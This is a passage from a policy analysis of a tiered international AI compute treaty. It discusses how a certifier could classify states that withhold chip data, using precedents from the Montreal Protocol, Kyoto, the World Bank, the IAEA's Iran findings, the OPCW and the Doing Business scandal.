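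The parties applied the time limits less strictly than they were written. Read literally, the last extension ended in October 1998. But UNEP's *Decision XV/17*, from 2003, names nine countries that had been in the favourable class temporarily. Cambodia, Nauru, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Suriname had now reported, so the parties lifted their temporary status. Cape Verde, Guinea-Bissau, São Tomé and Principe, and Somalia had reported no consumption or production data, although all four had received help collecting it. The parties declared these four in non-compliance and urged them to report, but the decision did not remove them from the favourable class.

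Many of these countries had only recently joined, so a two-year period that began in 1994 made little sense for them. A tiered AI treaty should start the period when each state misses its own deadline, and make it much shorter than two years because computing capacity grows so fast.

Victor points out that the threat to withdraw a country's classification, which worked on Mauritania, applied only to baseline data. Annual data remained chronically late and incomplete, and a country could miss those deadlines without losing its benefits. If an AI treaty had the same gap, a state could submit an accurate opening register, receive the benefits of a light tier, and then stop reporting as its data centres filled up.

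### Deliberately cautious estimates

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that capped the emissions of developed countries, had a stricter approach. Each country estimated its own emissions with agreed methods, and teams of experts reviewed the results. Where a country did not use those methods, Article 5.2 required "appropriate adjustments", according to the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention to which the protocol belongs. The procedure had four steps:

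1. Reviewers identified a part of the country's figures that was missing or did not follow the guidelines.
2. They gave the country a chance to correct it within a set time.
3. If the problem remained, they calculated a replacement. The UNFCCC's technical guidance asked them to use similar methods for similar problems in every country, as far as possible.
4. They made the replacement conservative for the country concerned, so that it would not understate emissions.

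A country had little to gain from leaving a gap in its data, since the reviewers would probably fill it with a higher number than the country would have reported.

A chip certifier could use the same procedure for part of a return. Suppose a state documents 700,000 H100-equivalents but refuses to report its military sites. The certifier's best estimate for those sites is 150,000, and it thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the true number is within a factor of 1.65 of that. A cautious certifier could use the 75th percentile, which the true number has a one-in-four chance of exceeding. That would add about 210,000, for a total of 910,000, and the state would stay in the middle tier. The 95th percentile would add about 340,000, for a total of 1,040,000, and put the state in the top tier. The drafters of a treaty with automatic thresholds should therefore specify the percentile,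 because "conservative" is too vague.

They should also specify whether a cautious estimate of each quantity is high or low. Kyoto set each country's limit as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990, so a high estimate for that year would have loosened the limit. Similarly, a cautious estimate is high for installed chips but low for scrapped ones.

### Leaving a country unclassified

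The World Bank can leave a country unclassified when it lacks the data to put it in an income group. The Bank says it classed Venezuela as upper-middle income until the Bank's 2021 fiscal year, then left it unclassified for lack of data. It also left Ethiopia temporarily unclassified in the year to June 2026.

Both countries are now classified again. La Tercera's *Chile y Uruguay son los únicos países de la región clasificados como* reported that Venezuela returned in July 2026 as a lower-middle-income economy, one group below its last classification. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) shows no gap for Ethiopia after the 2024 data, and the Bank's totals for each group imply that it returned as low income.

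The World Bank reported no downward moves in that update only because Venezuela was not assigned to any income group before it. Venezuela's income per head must have fallen below the line at some point in those years, but the official classifications do not show when.

Organisations that rely on the Bank's groups had to decide for themselves what to do about the gaps:

- ESMO's *Developing Country List* (2026), from a European society of cancer specialists, still had Venezuela as upper-middle income from January 2026.
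- Trinity College Dublin's *World Bank Group Classified Low and Lower-Middle Income Countries FY 26* kept Ethiopia on the list "based on historical classifications".
- ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), from an American body that accredits pharmacy education, gave neither country a tier.

The Bank avoided this problem in its own lending. It keeps a separate list of who may borrow and on what terms, and both countries stayed on that list while they had no income group.

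It also has a default for cases where the data exist but the method works poorly. In July 2026 it kept Argentina and Türkiye in the upper-middle group because its currency conversion method is unreliable under persistently high inflation, La Tercera reported.

Under an AI treaty, a state whose verified data are missing still needs a provisional tier. Without one, exporters would not know which licensing rules applied to the state, and inspectors would not know how often to visit. Some would use its old tier and others none. Leaving a country blank does little harm in a statistical table, and it is honest about the missing data. The certifier could be just as honest by publishing a note that the data are missing alongside the provisional tier.

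### A rule for choosing the tier

The certifier can make two mistakes. It can raise a state that belongs in the lower tier, or it can miss one that belongs in the higher tier. Call the costs of these mistakes *C_false* and *C_miss*, and let *p* be the probability that the state is over the line. Raising the state has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C_false*, and leaving it where it is has an expected cost of *p* × *C_miss*. Raising it is the cheaper choice if:

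*p* > *C_false* ÷ (*C_false* + *C_miss*)

Suppose State A sends no return and outside evidence puts it at 800,000 H100-equivalents. The error has a log standard deviation of 0.4, which means there is about a two-in-three chance that the true total is within a factor of 1.5 of the estimate, between roughly 540,000 and 1.19 million. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that State A is over one million is:

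*p* = 1 − Φ(ln(1,000,000 ÷ 800,000) ÷ 0.4) = 1 − Φ(0.56) ≈ 29%

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. If a miss is four times as bad as a false raise, the cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent, so State A moves up. State A is probably below the line, but the expected loss is 0.71 if the certifier raises it and 1.15 if the certifier does not.

The next table shows the lowest estimate that would put a state in the top tier, first with State A's uncertainty and then with much better data.

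| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false raise | Cut-off | Poor data (log standard deviation 0.4) | Good data (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 33% | 842,000 | 958,000 |
| 4 | 20% | 714,000 | 919,000 |
| 9 | 10% | 599,000 | 880,000 |

If State A really has 800,000, it can return to the middle tier by opening its records, because better data would cut the probability that it is over the line from 29 to about 1 per cent. The incentive reverses if negotiators decide that a false raise is worse than a miss. If they weighted it four times as heavily, a state with poor data would move up only if its estimate exceeded 1.4 million, and any state between one million and that figure would have a reason to keep its data poor.

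The rule gives sensible results for both states in the first table. The large state, with an outside estimate of 900,000 and the same uncertainty, has a 40 per cent chance of being over the threshold, so it moves up. For the small state, even a tenfold error leaves the probability close to zero, so it stays in the lowest tier without a special exemption.

Provisional classification is weaker against a state that hides its chips well. If outsiders could find evidence of only 600,000, the probability that the state was over the line would be 10 per cent, and it would stay in the middle tier however many it had. But a refusal to report is also evidence that a state is over the line. Suppose states over the line are three times as likely to withhold data as states below it (an invented ratio). A refusal would then triple the odds and raise the probability from 10 to 25 per cent, enough to move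 the state up. Nobody could measure that ratio until the treaty had been in force for years, and a certifier that chose its own would have a lot of discretion. The treaty should set the ratio in advance, and the certifier should apply it only to states that could have reported.

### Who sets the costs

State A moves up only if a miss is judged more than about 2.5 times as bad as a false raise, so whoever chooses that ratio decides State A's tier. Its government would emphasise the burden of needless inspections, while its rivals would emphasise the danger of an unmonitored training run, and statistics cannot determine which matters more.

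This is a political judgement, so the parties should make it when they negotiate the treaty, before they know whose data will be missing. The certifier would then estimate only the probability. Governments are likely to insist on this division anyway. UNEP's *Report of the 6th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1994) records that several delegates at the meeting, which adopted Decision VI/5, warned against letting subordinate bodies modify the parties' duties and entitlements.

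The certifier could still influence the result through the uncertainty it assigns. With an estimate of 800,000 and a cut-off of 20 per cent, State A moves up from the middle tier only if the log standard deviation is above about 0.27. The certifier should therefore derive the uncertainty from the past errors of each kind of estimate and share the calculation with the parties.

### Provisional duties and time limits

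The two costs differ from one duty to another. An unnecessary inspection wastes some time and may expose a few secrets, but a missed one can't be made up later, whereas contributions can be settled afterwards. The certifier could apply the rule to each duty separately, with ratios such as these, which are only illustrative:

| Top-tier duty | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false raise | Cut-off | Applies to State A at 29%? |
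|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all chip records and report monthly | 9 | 10% | yes |
| Let inspectors count chips at large sites | 4 | 20% | yes |
| License large training runs | 2 | 33% | no |
| Pay top-tier contributions | 1 | 50% | no |

The ratio for licensing is the most debatable. Someone who thinks a single unlicensed run could be disastrous would set it much higher than 2, and State A would then need licences too. Whatever the ratio, a state should gain privileges only after its data are verified. Otherwise, if the top tier comes with a council seat, a state could obtain one by losing its records.

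Splitting the duties makes the tiers somewhat less simple, which is tolerable if the split lasts only a few months. The duties that apply first also produce the missing data. If State A lets inspectors in, they may find that it has 800,000 H100-equivalents, and the provisional classification can end.

If State A refuses, its position should get worse with time. This happens partly on its own, because its capacity probably keeps growing while the last evidence gets older, so the current estimate becomes higher and less certain. The treaty could also set a deadline after which a state with an estimate above some minimum, say 300,000, would take on every top-tier duty until inspectors had counted its chips. The deadline could be two missed quarterly returns, for instance. The minimum would keep small states out of the top tier.

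The certifier needs deadlines as well. Otherwise, a state that sends its data late could stay in a heavier tier for months because the inspectors are busy. If the inspectors do not arrive within 60 days after the state submits complete data, the state's own figure could apply until they do.

### States that cannot report and states that will not

Many delegates at the 1994 ozone meeting described their countries' progress, and several said that developing countries had particular difficulty collecting data. Victor notes that Italy also had severe bureaucratic problems preparing its reports, and that the European Community struggled with trade between its members and with business secrets.

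A certifier can't read a government's intentions, so it needs a test based on conduct. Decision VI/5 contains a good one, since only countries that asked for help could get more time. A government with nothing to hide can easily ask for help, but one with 40,000 undeclared chips would be reluctant to let foreign experts reconstruct its records. A treaty could make the test harder to fake by requiring the state to give those experts access to import records and to its large data centres. Help doesn't guarantee that the data will be produced, as the four countries whose data were still missing in 2003 show, but it lets the certifier see whether the state is trying.

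Classification is difficult when a state has several hundred thousand H100-equivalents and lacks data for reasons partly outside its control. If the missing data are about chips that State A's companies rent in State B, the certifier should ask State B for the operator's records and should not count the gap as evidence against State A. If a war has cut off a region, the certifier may have to rely temporarily on satellite images and power records.

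Some governments will say that their own law does not allow them to collect the data. This is a fair excuse for a state that has just joined and whose parliament has not yet passed a reporting statute, so the certifier could be barred from drawing any inference from missing company returns during a new member's first year. After that the excuse should expire, because the state has the power to change its law. Inspections and record-keeping could still apply provisionally during the first year if the estimate warranted them, because a state can be honest about why it has no figures and still have more than a million H100-equivalents.

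## Who makes the determination, and on what authority

Suppose the certified total for State A is 1,040,000 H100-equivalents. Someone still has to determine that State A now belongs in the top tier, and its government then has to explain to its parliament and companies why foreign inspectors are coming. The government is more likely to cooperate if it thinks whoever made the finding had a right to make it.

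### Where a technical finding gets its authority

The oldest answer is that the authority comes from State A's consent. In the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the rules binding on states come from their own free will. On this view, the finding needs no authority of its own, because State A accepted the threshold and the certifier when it joined the treaty.

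Governments have sometimes agreed in advance to be bound by decisions they vote against. Under Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority of the parties, including majorities of both developing and developed countries, can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical for every party. So far, the parties have always made these decisions by consensus.

But consent covers only what State A could foresee. In an earlier example, State A's total was 960,000 when measured by 16-bit speed and 1.15 million when measured by 8-bit speed. If the technical body switched from one measure to the other, State A could fairly object that it had never agreed to the change.

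A second answer is expertise. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas described networks of professionals with recognised competence in a field, who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests of valid knowledge, and a policy goal. Haas argued that governments uncertain about a problem turn to such networks, and that the experts then influence how those governments see their interests. The scientists who studied the ozone layer were one of his cases.

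This account fits the choice of a threshold better than it fits the determination. Governments are uncertain about how much computing is dangerous, although AI researchers disagree about it far more than ozone scientists did about CFCs by the late 1980s. But State A is not uncertain about its own chips. It probably knows more about them than the experts do, and it will object that the experts are biased or mistaken. Expertise may do more to convince other governments, which can't count State A's chips themselves.

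A third answer is fair procedure. Thomas Franck, a lawyer, argued in *The Power of Legitimacy among Nations* (1990) that states feel drawn to comply with rules they believe were made through a proper process. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005), Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart called on international bodies to be transparent, allow participation, give reasons for their decisions and offer a chance of review. Under such a procedure, State A would see the draft finding, have time to answer it, receive written reasons and be able to appeal.

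If State A's computing grows by 16 per cent a quarter, it can add about 166,000 H100-equivalents during a 90-day appeal. The top-tier duties would therefore have to apply during the appeal, except perhaps for payments.

In *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance*, Davis, Kingsbury and Merry (2012) are more sceptical of technical findings. They define an indicator as a named collection of rank-ordered data presented as representing the performance of units such as countries. Whoever produces one has to simplify, and in doing so decides what counts as good performance. Once it is published, people tend to argue about a country's score and forget the choices behind it, which gives the producer power.

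A published list of tiers would be open to the same criticism. An entry such as "State A: 1,040,000, top tier" depends on somebody's choice of attribution rule, conversion factors and the one-million threshold, even though it looks like a measurement. Those choices don't make the count wrong, but governments have good reason to make them openly in the treaty and leave as few as possible to the technical body.

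### How expert bodies get their members

The UN and its treaties have several expert bodies whose findings affect what states may do or receive. They differ mostly in what happens after the experts deliver their findings.

| Body | Members | Who appoints them | Effect of a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Committee for Development Policy | 24 | ECOSOC, on the Secretary-General's nomination | recommendation that governments can delay |
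| Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel | about 20 | the parties | advice before the parties decide |
| Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf | 21 | parties to the law of the sea convention, by election | recommendation that can make a state's boundary final |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | none in law |

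A country must agree before it joins the list of least developed countries, and Zimbabwe declined to join although it met the criteria. But a country can be removed from the list without its agreement. A tiered treaty needs the same rules, because few states would volunteer for heavier duties. However, the Committee for Development Policy can't stop governments from granting more time than it recommends, as Bangladesh's three extra years show.

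The ozone panel's members include people from industry, who know which substitutes for a chemical work. One of its committees examines each country's request to keep using the pesticide methyl bromide and recommends how many tonnes to allow, and the parties then decide. An AI body would also need insiders, since many of the people who understand large clusters work for chipmakers or cloud companies.

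The Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf comes closest to certification. A coastal state that claims seabed beyond 200 nautical miles submits its own survey data. Seven members examine the claim, none of whom may be a national of that state or have advised it. The full commission then adopts recommendations by a two-thirds majority. If the state bases its boundary on them, the boundary is final and binding. If the state disagrees, it can submit a new claim.

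Russia made the first submission in December 2001. The commission asked it to revise its Arctic claim, and Russia submitted a revised claim in 2015, which the commission largely accepted in 2023. Russia did this work because it wanted something only the commission could give. State A would have no similar reason to submit data to a certifier that could only add to its duties, unless the treaty attached a benefit to certified figures, such as easier access to imported chips.

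### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN already has an expert body for AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote, created a panel of 40 people who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees can't serve.

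There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, and three UN bodies reviewed them. The United States then demanded a recorded vote on Guterres's list, and in February 2026 the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it.

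The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Another statement quoted in Inquirer said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The United States also considered the panel's selection opaque. Ukraine abstained because of one member, a Russian nominee who it said helped run a large state-owned bank. Disclosure rules evidently did not settle that complaint. Britain's delegate urged the members to publish how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

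The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first findings on 1 July 2026, and its next annual report is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report*. The panel reported that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. Pilz and colleagues had published the same shares in 2025, so the panel was probably repeating a tracker's estimate.

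The panel could not certify tiers under its present mandate, which is to review existing research in "non-prescriptive" reports and does not cover military AI. Its seats also hardly reflect who would carry the heaviest duties. Two countries that together have nine-tenths of that computing power can fill at most four of the 40. That is reasonable for a scientific review, but neither country would be likely to let such a body decide its tier.

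### Vetoes in the MIRI draft

The technical body in the MIRI draft has the opposite design. It sits under the governing council, on which the United States and China each hold a veto. The council appoints the body's head for four years, renewable once, and can recall that person. The council's members also pay the regular budget. Scher and colleagues defend this design as reflecting who has the power to make an agreement work, and they want a small council so that it can act quickly.

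The draft goes further for training runs, requiring written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site for any run above 10^22 FLOP. Either side can refuse. Neither country has to trust a neutral expert, because each has its own inspectors there. A laboratory in a third country, however, would need approval from two sets of foreign inspectors.

If a treaty used this council for tiers, the vetoes might matter less for the two members, which would probably start in the top tier, but they would matter for the members' allies and partners. If State A were an American ally, Washington could block its move to a higher tier, and Beijing could do the same for a partner of China. A state with no ally on the council would lack this protection and could join the council's debates only by invitation.

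The body's head can act alone only when waiting would create a security risk. The head can then immediately change a training threshold or the size at which chip clusters come under monitoring, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If the same rule applied to tiers, State A could move up for a month and then back down because one council member objected.

A treaty could let a determination stand unless every council member votes to reject it. The WTO has a similar rule for trade disputes. Before 1995, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. Under the WTO's rules, members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it.

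This means no state can veto the finding, but a powerful one can still obstruct the institution that makes it. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. An AI treaty would need rules for appointments and funding that work without unanimity, for instance by keeping the current head in office and last year's budget in force until the council agrees on new ones. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to sign such a treaty at present.

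### Iran and the IAEA Board

At the IAEA, the Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, decides whether inspectors' findings amount to non-compliance. Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes it to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, the agency's Statute requires it to report the state to the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes this procedure as automatic in theory. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* explains that the Board can make the finding and the report together or one after the other.

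At the Board's request, the agency's staff delivered a full assessment of Iran on 31 May 2025. They concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, which were part of a programme that ran until the early 2000s. They could not determine whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared stock or kept outside inspection.

On 12 June 2025, the Board turned this into a legal finding. Its resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance, but postponed the report to the Security Council. The Board did not order that report until September 2026, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

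| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Iran is in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 June 2026 | Iran has not remedied it | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Russia and China voted against all three resolutions. Both have a veto in the Security Council, so action there is unlikely.

Iran's *Joint statement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2025) called the staff report politicised and said the resolution was worse because it contradicted that report. Iran also argued that the Board had closed these old questions in 2015. The same day, it announced a new enrichment site and faster centrifuges at its Fordow plant. Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) reported that, after another resolution in November, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at bombed sites.

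It is hard to tell how much of this resulted from the Board's finding, because Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the June vote and the United States joined later that month. Iran's foreign minister has suggested that the finding gave the attackers political cover, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. In the resolution, the Board had stressed its support for a diplomatic solution.

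Separating the two steps let the staff report that they did not know where the material was, while governments took responsibility for judging Iran's conduct. The staff still faced anger. By the end of June, France, Germany and Britain had condemned threats against the Director General, Rafael Grossi, in FCDO's *E3 Foreign Ministers' statement* (2025).

The gap between the two steps also let Iran quote the staff against the Board. State A would do the same if inspectors reported "about 1,040,000, with some uncertainty" and a council then declared it over the threshold. The inspectors should therefore have to answer the treaty's exact question, so that nobody has to translate their report into a legal conclusion.

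The Board's voting is a poor model for assigning tiers, because a chip count should not depend on which governments hold seats that year. The Board also took 15 months to carry out a step its Statute requires, which would be far too slow for AI computing.

### The OPCW's power to name attackers

The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, is a harder case for the consent account. Its inspectors in Syria could at first establish only whether someone had used chemical weapons. A joint OPCW-UN body named those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in late 2017.

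In June 2018 Britain and others proposed that the OPCW's own staff should identify the attackers. Members approved this by 82 votes to 24, more than the required two-thirds. Russia argued that the vote in effect rewrote the convention, which members can formally amend only if no state votes against the change. Supporters replied that the convention already let members take the measures needed to uphold its ban.

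Both positions are understandable. A state that joined in the 1990s had accepted decisions by two-thirds majority, but it might not have expected one that gave the staff such an important new task. An AI treaty should avoid this dispute by naming the certifier and its powers from the start. If the parties create an inspectorate that only reports, and later let it decide tiers by majority vote, the first state moved to a higher tier will probably say that it never consented.

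In their first report, published in April 2020, the new investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. They left the legal finding of non-compliance to the member governments, which suspended Syria's voting rights a year later by 87 votes to 15. Governments thus kept the power to impose penalties even after the staff could name an attacker. A tiered treaty could likewise leave fines to member governments, while the ordinary duties of a tier apply automatically.

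OPCW staff have faced pressure from several sides. In April 2002 the United States persuaded members to dismiss the organisation's head, José Bustani, in the middle of his term, by a vote of 48 to 7 with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful in 2003, too late to reinstate him. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network.

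That history is a warning about the power in the MIRI draft to recall the head of the technical body. Scher and colleagues require consensus for the council's proactive decisions, so neither the United States nor China could dismiss the head without the other's agreement. The head is less protected at reappointment, because either government could refuse a second term to someone whose findings it disliked, which would put pressure on a head who wants one. A single longer term, perhaps six years, would remove that pressure.

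### Altered data in Doing Business

*Doing Business* was a World Bank report that ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments sought a high rank, and an American aid agency, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, used some of the data to decide which countries qualified for grants.

The Bank suspended the report in August 2020 after staff raised concerns about altered data. A review found irregularities affecting four countries. These are the ranks that it corrected:

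| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The fourth country, the United Arab Emirates, kept its rank. China had ranked 78th the year before, and the draft for 2018 put it at 85th. The Bank's leaders were then seeking China's support for an increase in the Bank's capital. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the Bank, reported in September 2021 that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and aides to its president had pressed the team to look for changes. It found that staff then altered several of China's scores until the country was back at 78th. Georgieva denied wrongdoing. The Bank ended the report, and the IMF, which Georgieva led by then, reviewed the allegations and kept her in her post.

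The pressure came from inside the institution, through managers who also needed something from China while they were ranking it, so no Chinese official had to change a number. An AI secretariat that depended on State A for a tenth of its budget would be in a similar position. The people who certify totals should not report to those who raise the money. They should log every change to a draft figure, with the reason and the name of the person who asked for it.

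Changing a few inputs was enough to restore China's rank. A similar change to a chip count, such as a revised estimate of how many chips are broken, would look like ordinary technical work.

The altered data were a separate problem from the one Davis, Kingsbury and Merry describe. Trade unions and the International Labour Organization had objected for years to an indicator that gave countries better scores for making workers easier to dismiss, and the Bank eventually dropped it from the ranking. Nobody had falsified any data in that case. Auditors of a chip count would catch a false entry, but they would not detect that the unit favours some states, because they would use the same unit.

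### States with few experts of their own

Azerbaijan lost six places in the World Bank's *Doing Business* rankings, and Jordan lost first place among the most improved countries. Both learned why from the Bank's own review. A government that can't recalculate a figure has to trust the institution that publishes it, and many governments would have to do so under an AI treaty. The UN panel found that most countries, including some advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Counting chips is easier, but settling disputes over utilisation or conversion factors would still require engineers.

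Most of these states would be far below any threshold. They would need expertise mainly to judge other countries' tiers, such as when voting on a penalty or deciding whether to license an export. In the votes on Iran, board members without a large intelligence service had little information except the staff report and what their allies told them.

A treaty could give them some help. Developing countries can get subsidised lawyers for trade disputes from the Advisory Centre on WTO Law, an independent organisation in Geneva that opened in 2001. The 2018 OPCW decision also lets a state investigating a chemical attack on its territory ask the organisation for experts. A similar centre for AI could lend engineers to a government that wants to contest its own total or check a rival's. Ten engineers would cost about $4 million a year at the rate per inspector assumed earlier. As with the continental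 shelf commission, anyone who advised a state should have no part in certifying its figure.
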